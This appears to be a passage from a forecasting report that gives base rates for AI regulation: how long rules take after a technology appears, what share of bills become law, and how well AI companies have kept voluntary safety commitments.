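The EU figures have the same problem. When one rule covers several earlier models, the newest model automatically has the shortest lag.

| Model | Release | Months to China's generative AI rules (August 2023) | Months to EU duties for general-purpose models (August 2025) |
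|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 39 | 62 |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 8.5 | 32 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 | 29 |

Regulators appear to speed up as you read down either column, but each column contains only one regulatory event. A model released in July 2025 would therefore have had an EU lag of less than a month. According to the study, the apparent acceleration is probably an artefact of this kind. Six milestones in four jurisdictions give 24 observations, but these reflect far fewer separate government decisions.

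### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans some, such as social scoring, and places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The dates below come mainly from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The date of the Parliament's June 2023 vote comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024).

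| Date | Step | Years since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 6 December 2022 | Council agrees its position | 1.6 |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament agrees its position | 2.1 |
| 9 December 2023 | Council and Parliament reach a deal | 2.6 |
| 21 May 2024 | Council gives final approval | 3.1 |
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force | 3.3 |
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans apply | 3.8 |
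| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 4.3 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules apply | 5.3 |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI "nudification" apps applies | 5.6 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 6.6 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | 7.3 |

A question about when "the AI Act becomes law" could resolve on several of these dates. Nobody had to stop or change anything on the day the Act entered into force, though that is the obvious date to choose. The date for general-purpose models is also ambiguous, because their developers' duties applied from August 2025 but the provision for fining those developers did not apply until a year later. Those two dates are 32 and 44 months after ChatGPT's release.

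The last two dates reflect a postponement. High-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It delayed the stand-alone duties by 16 months, less than a week before they were due, and the product duties by 12 months. The amendment took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 months for the original Act.

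Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Under the Act, a system that follows official European standards is presumed to comply, so companies wanted the standards before the duties began. The Commission requested them in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. The European Parliament reports that by October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

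Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mainly bought time and made mostly cosmetic changes to a law that demands too much of high-risk systems. If that is right, the same pressure could return as December 2027 approaches, so forecasts should leave some room for a second postponement.

### Existing powers and new rules

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT long before any of the AI Act's duties applied. On 30 March 2023, 120 days after ChatGPT's release, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It had opened an urgent investigation after wide media coverage and a data breach (Liguori and Foco, 2023). The Garante needed no new law because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already let authorities restrict data processing (DataGuidance, *Italy*, 2023).

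After OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, the Garante set out its conditions (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, *ChatGPT*, 2023). OpenAI had until 30 April to explain how it used personal data, let people object to that use, and ask users to confirm their age. It had until the end of September to introduce a stronger system for checking age. ChatGPT was available again on 28 April, 29 days after the order (ANSA, *ChatGPT available in Italy again*, 2023).

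The penalty took until November 2024, when the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training its models without an adequate legal basis. A court in Rome suspended that decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The ruling rested almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) says that no other European authority had issued a final decision about the period when ChatGPT launched. It also credits the 2023 order with quick and concrete changes to the product, without a fine.

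Italy's order does not count as a first binding rule for AI under the definition of regulatory lag, because the GDPR covers personal data in general. But the order did bind OpenAI, so it would count under a loosely worded forecasting question about "regulatory action". Regulators have long extended old law like this. In 1880, four years after Bell's patent, an English court held that a telephone was legally a telegraph, which brought it under the Post Office's existing monopoly.

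China's approach lies between Italy's order and the EU's new statute. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments for a month, according to Digital Policy Alert. According to its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the agency approved the text at a meeting on 23 May, issued it with six other bodies on 10 July, and set 15 August as the starting date. The rules became binding 126 days after the draft was published and 258 days after the release of ChatGPT.

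Moving this quickly was easier because government agencies issued the rules without needing a legislature to pass them, and because they could build on China's earlier rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. A forecaster who applied China's 258 days to a statute in Brussels or Washington would expect it far too soon.

| Action | Legal basis | Days after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
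| Italy's order to OpenAI | Existing data protection law | 120 |
| China's generative AI rules take effect | New agency rules | 258 |
| EU bans on certain uses take effect | New statute | 795 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models take effect | New statute | 976 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the EU had already been working on the Act for 19 months when ChatGPT appeared. Without that head start, its new duties would probably have come even later.

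### Has AI been regulated faster?

The 2026 study compares AI with aviation, telephones and nuclear power, and finds that AI timelines are short by comparison. However, it measures the historical cases from an invention, such as the first telephone patent or the first flight, and several of the AI cases from the release of a particular product, decades after the field began. AI looks quite different when measured from other starting points.

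| Start of the clock | Years to China's generative AI rules (2023) | Years to the EU's first bans (2025) | Years to the full AI Act (2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956: Dartmouth workshop | 67 | 69 | 72 |
| 2012: AlexNet | 11 | 12 | 16 |
| 2022: ChatGPT | 0.7 | 2.2 | 5.7 |

AlexNet was an image-recognition system whose success persuaded many researchers to adopt neural networks. It may be AI's closest match to the first flight, since it showed that a method worked before most people had any use for it. Counting from AlexNet, AI rules are arriving at about the average pace. The first Chinese rules on generative AI took 11 years, longer than the median of 7.5 for early rules on the eight older technologies. The full AI Act would take 16 years, somewhat less than the older technologies' median of 21.5 for broader rules.

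ChatGPT's release resembles the start of passenger flights more than the first flight, because that was when large numbers of people began to use the technology. Britain introduced aviation rules three years before the first scheduled service, and the United States did so 12 years after it. AI rules came 0.7 and 2.2 years after ChatGPT's release, which is within that range.

There is some evidence that rules now follow new technologies sooner. Among the eight technologies, the three that arrived before 1940 had a median lag of 15 years to an early rule, and the five later ones had a median of five years. But part of that drop arises because the table includes only technologies that already have a rule, which leaves out recent ones with long lags. A technology that arrived in 2010 can appear only if its first rule came within 16 years. If its lag were 34 years, like the telephone's, its first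 rule would not come until 2044.

Comparing AI with another digital subject avoids some of these problems. *Accountability in AI* (2021) found that the path from widely discussed principles to EU proposals looked about twice as fast for AI as for data protection. The OECD published its AI principles in 2019, and the Commission proposed the AI Act two years later. But proposals aren't binding, and the GDPR took 4.3 years from proposal to adoption and 6.3 years to full application. EU lawmakers adopted the AI Act faster, in 3.1 years, but gave companies longer to comply, so it will take 7.3 years from proposal to full application.

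Technology also spreads faster than it used to, which shortens the total lag even if governments work no faster. ChatGPT came two and a half years after GPT-3, and the EU's duties for such models followed 2.7 years after ChatGPT. The corresponding periods for American aviation were much longer, at 11 and 12 years, though the second difference would be smaller if the comparison were with Britain, which passed its aviation law in 1911. Governments have probably responded to generative AI somewhat faster than to most earlier technologies, but most of the large difference in such comparisons comes from measuring AI's lag from a later starting point.

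Forecasters could avoid the argument over when a technology arrived by measuring how quickly institutions respond once they learn of a problem. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) proposes a similar approach for robots and other AI systems with physical bodies. This approach would track the delay before regulators receive information separately from the time they then take to act. Nobody has yet collected such data across technologies.

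### Starting figures for a forecast

Because the date of invention is disputable, a forecast about AI rules should measure time from a formal step wherever one exists. A regulator that already has the power it needs can issue a binding order within four months of a major product's release, as Italy's did, but most authorities issued none. For agency rules in China, about four months from a published draft is a reasonable guide, though it rests on one case.

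The GDPR and the AI Act suggest that a broad EU technology law takes three to four and a half years from proposal to adoption, and six to seven and a half years from proposal until every duty applies. Both laws passed, so these ranges don't account for the chance that a proposal fails. If no government has proposed anything, the early-rule median of 7.5 years from a technology's arrival is a rough guide at best, because the wait ranged from four to 34 years among the eight technologies.

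## What share of bills become law?

About 3% of the bills introduced in the US Congress between 2013 and 2022 became law. In state legislatures the share is closer to one in six, and for state bills on AI it was about one in eight in 2025. These enactment rates give the chance that a particular bill will pass, which is usually much lower than the chance that a legislature will pass some law on the subject.

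### The federal rate

Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024) counts bills and laws for every two-year Congress from 1947 to 2022. The totals below combine the House and Senate.

| Congress | Bills introduced | Laws | Enactment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80th (1947–48) | 10,797 | 1,364 | 12.6% |
| 90th (1967–68) | 26,460 | 1,002 | 3.8% |
| 100th (1987–88) | 9,588 | 761 | 7.9% |
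| 110th (2007–08) | 11,179 | 460 | 4.1% |
| 112th (2011–12) | 10,612 | 284 | 2.7% |
| 115th (2017–18) | 11,416 | 443 | 3.9% |
| 117th (2021–22) | 15,234 | 365 | 2.4% |

The rate has fallen further since. The 118th Congress (2023–24) passed 274 laws, the fewest in modern history, according to Legis1. The 119th sits until January 2027. The president signed its 155th public law on 3 December 2026, as Incumbent's *Where bills stand in the 119th Congress* (2026) records. Members had introduced about 17,500 bills by then, according to USAFacts' *How many laws has Congress passed in its current term?* (2026), so the rate so far is 0.9%.

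That figure underestimates the final rate, because Congress passes many of its laws in its last weeks. The 118th Congress had passed only 137 laws at the same point, half its eventual total. If the 119th also doubles its count, it will finish with about 300 laws, or 1.7% of the bills introduced so far.

Congress now passes fewer laws than it once did, but more pages of legislation. The 80th Congress passed 906 public laws averaging 2.5 pages each, while the 117th passed 362 averaging 24 pages. Much of the extra length comes from combining many bills into one, which is one reason published enactment rates disagree.

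### Why published rates differ

Some counts of bills passed include resolutions, most of which only express an opinion or settle a chamber's internal business. Joint resolutions are an exception, because they have the force of law if approved. Rogers (2025), in *Congress as theatre*, reports that the 118th Congress passed 636 of 19,316 bills, or 3.3%, but 431 of the 636 were resolutions. The 274 measures that became law were 1.4% of the 19,316. Leaving out resolutions other than joint resolutions would raise that share to about 1.7%, if they made up 14% of all measures, as they did in the first eight months of 2026 (Congressional Record, *Résumé of Congressional Activity*, 2026).

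Counts also differ in whether they treat a bill as enacted when its contents become law through another bill. In 1965 Senator Abraham Ribicoff proposed stronger federal powers over vehicle safety, but his bill did not pass. The next year Senator Warren Magnuson, a committee chair, introduced a bill with much of the same language, and it became the federal vehicle safety law of 1966. A count of Ribicoff's bills would record a failure, although most of the policy became law.

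Political scientists call bills that become law inside other bills hitchhikers. *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020) found that more Senate bills become law as hitchhikers on House laws than on their own. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, who wrote it, identified hitchhikers with software that detects reused text, like a plagiarism checker. In LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, they estimate that about half of the bills that become law do so as hitchhikers, counting only bills that another law in the same Congress absorbed whole.

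The legislation tracker GovTrack uses a looser test, counting a bill as enacted if about a third or more of its provisions end up in enacted laws. For 2015–16, Free Government Information's *How a complex network of bills becomes a law* reports that about 3% of bills became law directly, 1% were identical to one that did, and almost 3% more had substantial parts incorporated. Together, about 7% of bills succeeded in some form, more than double the usual figure.

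The choice made an even larger difference in 2025. The 61 laws include 22 joint resolutions that overturned regulations, according to *Scalise's End of Year Recap*, which leaves 39 others. In The Fulcrum's *Congress's productive 2025 (And don't let anyone tell you otherwise)* (2025), GovTrack counts 196 enacted bills, including those absorbed into other bills. The year's defence authorisation act alone contained 40 other bills. *2025 State Sessions Recap* (Stowe and Xu, 2025), published by the policy-data company FiscalNote, reports that Congress enacted 2.3% of just over 10,000 bills. That implies about 230, far more than the president signed, so Stowe and Xu probably counted resolutions that had passed.

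| What counts as enacted in 2025 | Number | Share of about 10,000 bills |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, except those that overturned regulations | 39 | 0.4% |
| All laws | 61 | 0.6% |
| Laws and the bills absorbed into them | 196 | 2.0% |
| Stowe and Xu's count | about 230 | 2.3% |

All four rates cover only the first half of a two-year Congress, so they are lower than final rates would be. The count of signed laws is the right one for a question that names a bill number, but the count that includes absorbed bills is a better match for a question about whether a policy will become law.

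### How the odds improve by stage

Most bills fail in committee. By December 2026, 87% of the bills in the 119th Congress had gone to a committee and never left it. Bills that get further have much better odds, as *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2024) found for 2017 to 2023. The table covers the 117th Congress. Its first row comes from Brookings, and its fourth and fifth rows are calculated from Volden and Wiseman's percentages.

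| Stage reached | Became law on its own | On its own or inside another law |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced in either chamber | 2.4% | No figure |
| Senate bill that got past committee | 29% | 47% |
| House bill that passed the House | 28% | 40% |
| Senate bill that passed the Senate | 64% | No figure |
| House bill that reached the Senate floor | About 90% | No figure |

Passing the House therefore makes a bill about twelve times as likely to become law. The Senate takes no action on most of the House-passed bills that fail. In the 117th Congress, this happened to 56% of them.

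Whether one party controls both chambers matters less for House bills than for Senate bills. In all three Congresses that Volden and Wiseman studied, 28% of the bills that passed the House became stand-alone laws, whether or not one party held both chambers. Of the bills that passed the Senate, 46% became stand-alone laws under the divided government of 2019–20, compared with 64% in the next Congress.

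These rates are probably too high for a contested bill on AI. Many of the bills that become law are uncontroversial, and 30 of those the 118th Congress passed renamed post offices. A bill that passed the House on a party-line vote would have less than a 28% chance.

### Systems where the executive proposes the laws

In the European Union, only the Commission can propose most laws, and the majority of its proposals eventually pass, as the AI Act did. One exception was the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

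EU proposals become law more often than bills in Congress, partly because the two counts start at different stages. A member of Congress can introduce a bill to please supporters without expecting it to pass. The European Commission consults governments and industry before it proposes a law, so many weak ideas never become proposals. An EU proposal is therefore closer to a US bill that has cleared committee than to one just introduced.

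### AI bills in the states

Three published counts for 2025 give passage rates from 9.5% to 39%. The differences come mainly from which bills each one covers.

| Count | Bills | Passed | Rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | 12% | All bills related to AI |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | 20 | 9.5% | Bills likely to put duties on private companies |
| Denford and colleagues | 114 | 44 | 39% | Bills on government's own use and oversight of AI |

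The broadest count is in *2025 State of State AI Policy* by MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation. Of the 144 laws in that count, 67 restricted deepfakes, 22 applied only to public bodies, and 27 imposed no duties on anyone (some set up study groups, for example). Only 28 put specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI, and most of those were narrow.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) leaves out most of the bills that are easier to pass, including changes to criminal law, bills on elections and education, and bills that mention AI only incidentally. Its result is therefore the closest of the three to a base rate for regulating AI companies, although its 20 successes include some bills that had passed both chambers but still awaited a governor's decision.

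The 39% figure comes from *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Brookings Institution, 2026), in which Denford, Dawson and colleagues tracked 386 bills and grouped them into three themes. Government-focused bills passed at the highest rate, and they suggest this is because such bills are routine institution-building that few legislators oppose. Only 15.5% of bills on transparency and trust had passed.

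Both rates are provisional because the count stopped on 20 October 2025, when 64 of the 114 government-focused bills were still formally active. Their final rate could be anywhere from 39%, if all 64 fail, to 95%, if all pass. The lower end is far more likely, since most legislatures had already finished for the year. Earlier work by the same team found that no bill against non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material had yet become law, which is hard to reconcile with MultiState's count of 67 deepfake laws. An earlier cut-off date may explain some of the difference.

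### Are AI bills less likely to pass than others?

Stowe and Xu report an average enactment rate of 28% for state bills on all subjects in 2025, more than double the 12% MultiState reports for AI bills. The comparison is misleading for two reasons. They count nearly 29,000 enacted bills out of 135,500, or 21%, so the 28% must be an average of state rates in which a small legislature counts as much as New York's. Their count also seems to include resolutions. They list more than 3,200 bills passed in Texas, while a later FiscalNote report, *2026 State Session Recap Report* (van Erven, 2026), gives 1,206 for the same session.

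Van Erven's figures for every state and Washington, DC add up to about 19,800 laws from 122,600 bills, or 16%. A few legislatures were still in session when the count ended in August 2026, so the final rate will be slightly higher. The 12% rate for AI bills is only somewhat below the 16% average.

A bill's chance of becoming law depends much more on the state than on the bill's subject. Van Erven's rates range from 1.1% in Minnesota to 70% in Colorado, excluding Arkansas, which held a session almost entirely on budget bills. In the 15 states that enacted the most laws, the rates for different subjects range only from 20% to 36%. Bills on AI, privacy and online platforms are just 2.1% of new laws in those states. If no subject has a rate below 20%, that must be mostly because legislators there introduced few such bills, though Van Erven argues that it is because few of them pass.

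A high overall rate can hide a lower rate for major bills. A Colorado legislator told Stowe and Xu that around 60% of the state's bills are corrections or updates, and that the hundred or so with major policy content are more likely to fail. State rates, like federal ones, can also be too low because some bills become law as part of others. In Connecticut in 2024, legislators folded at least 122 bills into 33 others that became law, according to Inside Investigator's *Over 100 bill concepts incorporated into other legislation* (2024).

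### State AI laws in 2026

The Center on Technology Policy at New York University (NYU) counts AI laws but not the bills that failed. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The 2025 total reached 159 by the end of December, which is higher than MultiState's 144 because the two organisations define an AI law differently. If enactments follow the same pattern after July as in 2025, the 2026 total will be about 145.

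The number of states passing AI laws fell more sharply, from 39 to 29 by 1 July. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have contributed, but finds no clear pattern among the states that passed none. About 61% of states under full Republican control had passed an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

States that did legislate often chose the same topics. Fourteen passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products, up from two in 2025. Broad laws against discrimination by algorithms almost disappeared. Laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, spread slowly. California and New York passed theirs in 2025, and Illinois had passed one by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

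### Federal AI laws and the attempts to override the states

Congress has passed few laws specifically about AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal research, passed as part of a defence authorisation act. The AI Training Act of 2022 requires training for officials who buy AI systems. The Take It Down Act of 2025, on removing deepfakes and non-consensual sexual content, puts duties on online platforms. *Report Card for the 119th Congress* (Ornstein, 2026) lists it among the few achievements of an unproductive Congress. None of the three laws sets safety rules for frontier model developers.

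Some members of Congress have tried instead to stop states from regulating AI by passing a federal law that overrides, or pre-empts, state law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The budget bill appealed to supporters because special rules exempted it from the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block most legislation. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Supporters then tried and failed to add a similar one to the annual defence bill.

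In December 2025, President Trump turned to an executive order, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Department of Commerce to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order also listed subjects that the federal government should leave to the states, including child safety and data centres. According to Brennen, this list may help explain why states concentrated on those subjects in 2026. Federal lawmakers were still seeking limits on state AI laws in mid-2026.

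An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so it would not count as pre-emption in a forecasting question that requires a statute. It can still change how many state laws pass. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. The total number of state AI laws was growing, but NYU's count suggests that states were passing new ones slightly more slowly than the year before.

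### Colorado's AI act

A bill can also become law and never take effect as written. In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on "high-risk" AI systems, a category similar to the one in the EU's AI Act. It required developers and users of these systems to guard against discrimination, starting in February 2026. Legislators postponed the start to June 2026, then revised the act before that date and greatly reduced its scope. AI Law Tracker now lists a start date of 1 January 2027.

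A forecaster who correctly predicted in 2024 that Colorado would enact an AI law would still have been wrong to predict that companies would be carrying out the act's original duties by the end of 2026.

Other states weakened their bills before passing them. California's governor vetoed a frontier-model bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later. Texas legislators removed many of the duties on private companies from a broad AI bill before it became law in 2025. Forecasting questions should therefore specify what the law must contain.

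### One bill or any bill?

The share of bills that become law can fall while the number of new laws rises. MultiState counted 634 AI bills and 99 laws in 2024, a rate of 16%. In 2025 the rate dropped to 12%, but the number of laws rose by 45% because legislators introduced almost twice as many bills.

The rate per bill is the right base rate for whether a particular bill, such as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, will pass, but not for whether Congress will pass any law that restricts advanced AI. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills, and Brennen counts more than 100, of which 14 had become law by July 2026. Each bill had roughly a 14% chance of becoming law, but at least one state was almost certain to pass one.

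The calculation is the same as for treaty withdrawals. Suppose members of Congress introduce 50 bills to regulate frontier AI, each with an independent 1% chance of passing (the figures are invented). The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%.

That is probably too high, because the bills are not independent. They depend on the same committee chairs, the same president and the same public mood. One way to allow for this is to imagine two kinds of Congress. In a favourable one, which has a 10% chance of occurring, each bill has a 9.1% chance. In an unfavourable one, each has a 0.1% chance. The average is still 1%:

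0.1 × 9.1% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 1%

But the chance that at least one bill passes is now much lower:

0.1 × (1 − 0.909⁵⁰) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) = 14%

A favourable Congress is almost certain to pass at least one of the 50 bills, and an unfavourable one has only about a 5% chance of doing so. Most of the bills therefore add little to the chance that any passes, because they succeed in the same circumstances as the others.

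Bills can also compete, and if Congress will pass at most one frontier AI law, the 50 chances of 1% add up to 50%. The same 1% per bill is therefore consistent with very different chances that Congress will pass such a law.

| How the 50 bills are related | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| All pass or all fail | 1% |
| Strongly linked (9.1% each in a favourable Congress, 0.1% otherwise) | 14% |
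| Weakly linked (5.5% each in a favourable Congress, 0.5% otherwise) | 29% |
| Independent | 39% |
| At most one can pass | 50% |

Because the range is so wide, it is often better to count how many past sessions of a legislature produced any law of the required kind than to count individual bills. At least three of the four Congresses since 2019 passed a law specifically about AI. None of the four set safety rules for frontier developers, so Laplace's rule of succession gives the next Congress a 1/6, or 17%, chance of doing so. This figure is rough because there was little serious effort to pass such a law in the first of those Congresses and there is much more now.

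The states have a slightly longer record on frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum names five states where legislators introduced frontier model bills in 2025: California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Rhode Island. Three of the five had a law by October 2026, although the rate for individual bills on private-sector AI was below 10%. Illinois legislators succeeded on a later attempt, which would count as a failure and then an unrelated success in a one-year rate per bill.

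Some studies track policy proposals or issues instead of bills. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) checked whether 1,779 proposed changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002 happened within four years. Changes that about one in five affluent Americans supported happened around 18% of the time, and those that four in five supported happened around 45% of the time. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues on which lobbyists were active in Washington. After four years, policy had not changed on about 60% of them.

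These rates are many times higher than 3% because a proposal can succeed through any bill, through an agency's rules or in a later Congress. They also cover mostly prominent proposals, since pollsters and lobbyists tend to ignore the rest. A reasonable starting estimate is a 20–40% chance that a well-known AI proposal with organised support leads to some change in federal policy within four years. The chance of a statute is lower, because that range also includes agency rules and executive orders.

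## How often do companies keep voluntary commitments?

When legislatures don't act, governments often settle for voluntary commitments, which are public promises that companies make and no law enforces. Most leading AI companies sign them, and within two years the average signatory can show that it has met about half the terms. Companies are much less likely to keep a promise that has become expensive. At least four leading AI companies once pledged to pause development if their models became too dangerous, and all four have since weakened that pledge.

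AI codes are only a few years old, so the best evidence on whether such promises change behaviour comes from older industries.

### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association created Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Members assessed their own progress, and a decade later the association had not expelled any of them for falling short.

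In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the code reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that US factories must file, covering 3,606 chemical facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with those expected from a facility of its size in the same line of business.

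Member companies polluted more than similar non-members when the code began and improved more slowly afterwards. Total weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, so anyone who looked only at members would have thought the code was working.

The finding that members improved more slowly is uncertain. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, although that test relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. It is safer to conclude that the code had no detectable benefit for its members' emissions.

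King and Lenox explain why a code without sanctions can attract poor performers, a problem economists call adverse selection. If outsiders cannot tell which members follow the code, a firm with a bad record can hide among better ones and, after an accident, cite its membership as evidence that it was not negligent. Members may also relax once the code protects them from criticism, which is moral hazard. However, firms that joined after 1990 were no dirtier than existing members, so the code itself may not have attracted the polluters, many of which probably belonged to the association already.

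King and Lenox contrast the chemical code with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which was backed by a government regulator. The institute twice passed its assessments to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The chemical industry later moved towards outside checks too, and by 2002 it had replaced its codes and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

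### When voluntary programmes work

EPOnline's *Study* (2008) reports that Darnall and Sides combined nine studies of voluntary environmental programmes and found disappointing results for participants. Darnall suggested that the programmes' goals were too weak and that some companies took credit for joining without doing the work.

A much larger review reached a more hopeful conclusion. In *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes. Whether a programme improved its members' environmental performance depended on how rigorous its internal rules were. Clear objectives, independent monitoring and real penalties all make a programme more rigorous. Programmes with more rigorous rules also improved their members' financial results, which gives companies a reason to accept stricter rules.

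The US video game industry set up its own ratings board in 1994, after senators threatened to regulate violent games. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission sent teenagers into shops to buy games rated for ages 17 and over, and 85% succeeded. By 2011 only 13% did. That June the Supreme Court struck down a California law on selling violent games to minors, which made similar laws much less likely, but the figure was still 13% in 2013. The threat of regulation may have mattered more for starting the system than for keeping it going.

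Most AI codes have no comparable pressure behind them. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Gutierrez and Marchant describe a database of 634 AI "soft law" programmes from 2001 to 2019. These are principles, guidelines and standards that create expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce. Only about 30% publicly mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation. Even that share probably overstates real enforcement, because it includes internal committees and performance indicators as well as outside checks.

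Enforcement can come from outside government. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant gives the example of stem cell research, where leading journals publish only scientists who can show they follow agreed standards.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen on what they had done by the end of 2024.

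The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own published material showed it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest. They blame much of the disagreement on vague wording, such as the undefined phrase "protecting children" in one commitment.

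The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other signs that AI made an image or recording | 92% |
| Public reporting on what models can do and their risks | 64% |
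| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) | 35% |
| Helping to solve society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The paper contains two averages for this commitment because the text lists the software company Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, while the results table shows Palantir with full marks.

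### What a disclosure score measures

These scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. A company that kept 75% of its promises and published proof for 70% of the ones it kept would score about 53% (0.75 × 0.70), the study's average. Hidden compliance makes these companies look worse than they are, the opposite of the effect that hidden cheating has on measured compliance with treaties.

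Other features of the scoring also raise the results. The high average for watermarks includes companies that make no image or audio models and so had nothing to mark. Meta got the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

Some companies have published their own accounts of how they met the commitments, which in effect dispute the results. Meta says it shared information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its payments to people who find security flaws, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that lists the actions it has taken on each commitment, though they do not treat the page as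 proof of compliance.

None of this shows how much the commitments changed what companies did. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the first signatories scored well because their practices already fitted the terms. Downs and colleagues likewise argued that states often keep treaties because the terms require little of them.

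### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The total had reached twenty by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the text. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

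About half of the original sixteen companies met the deadline in some form. By two days before the Paris summit, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had found published policies from at least eight of them. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that most of the sixteen had fallen short of some part of the promise, including Meta and xAI, even though both had published documents.

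By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies (60%) had published a frontier safety policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies with none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published narrower documents.

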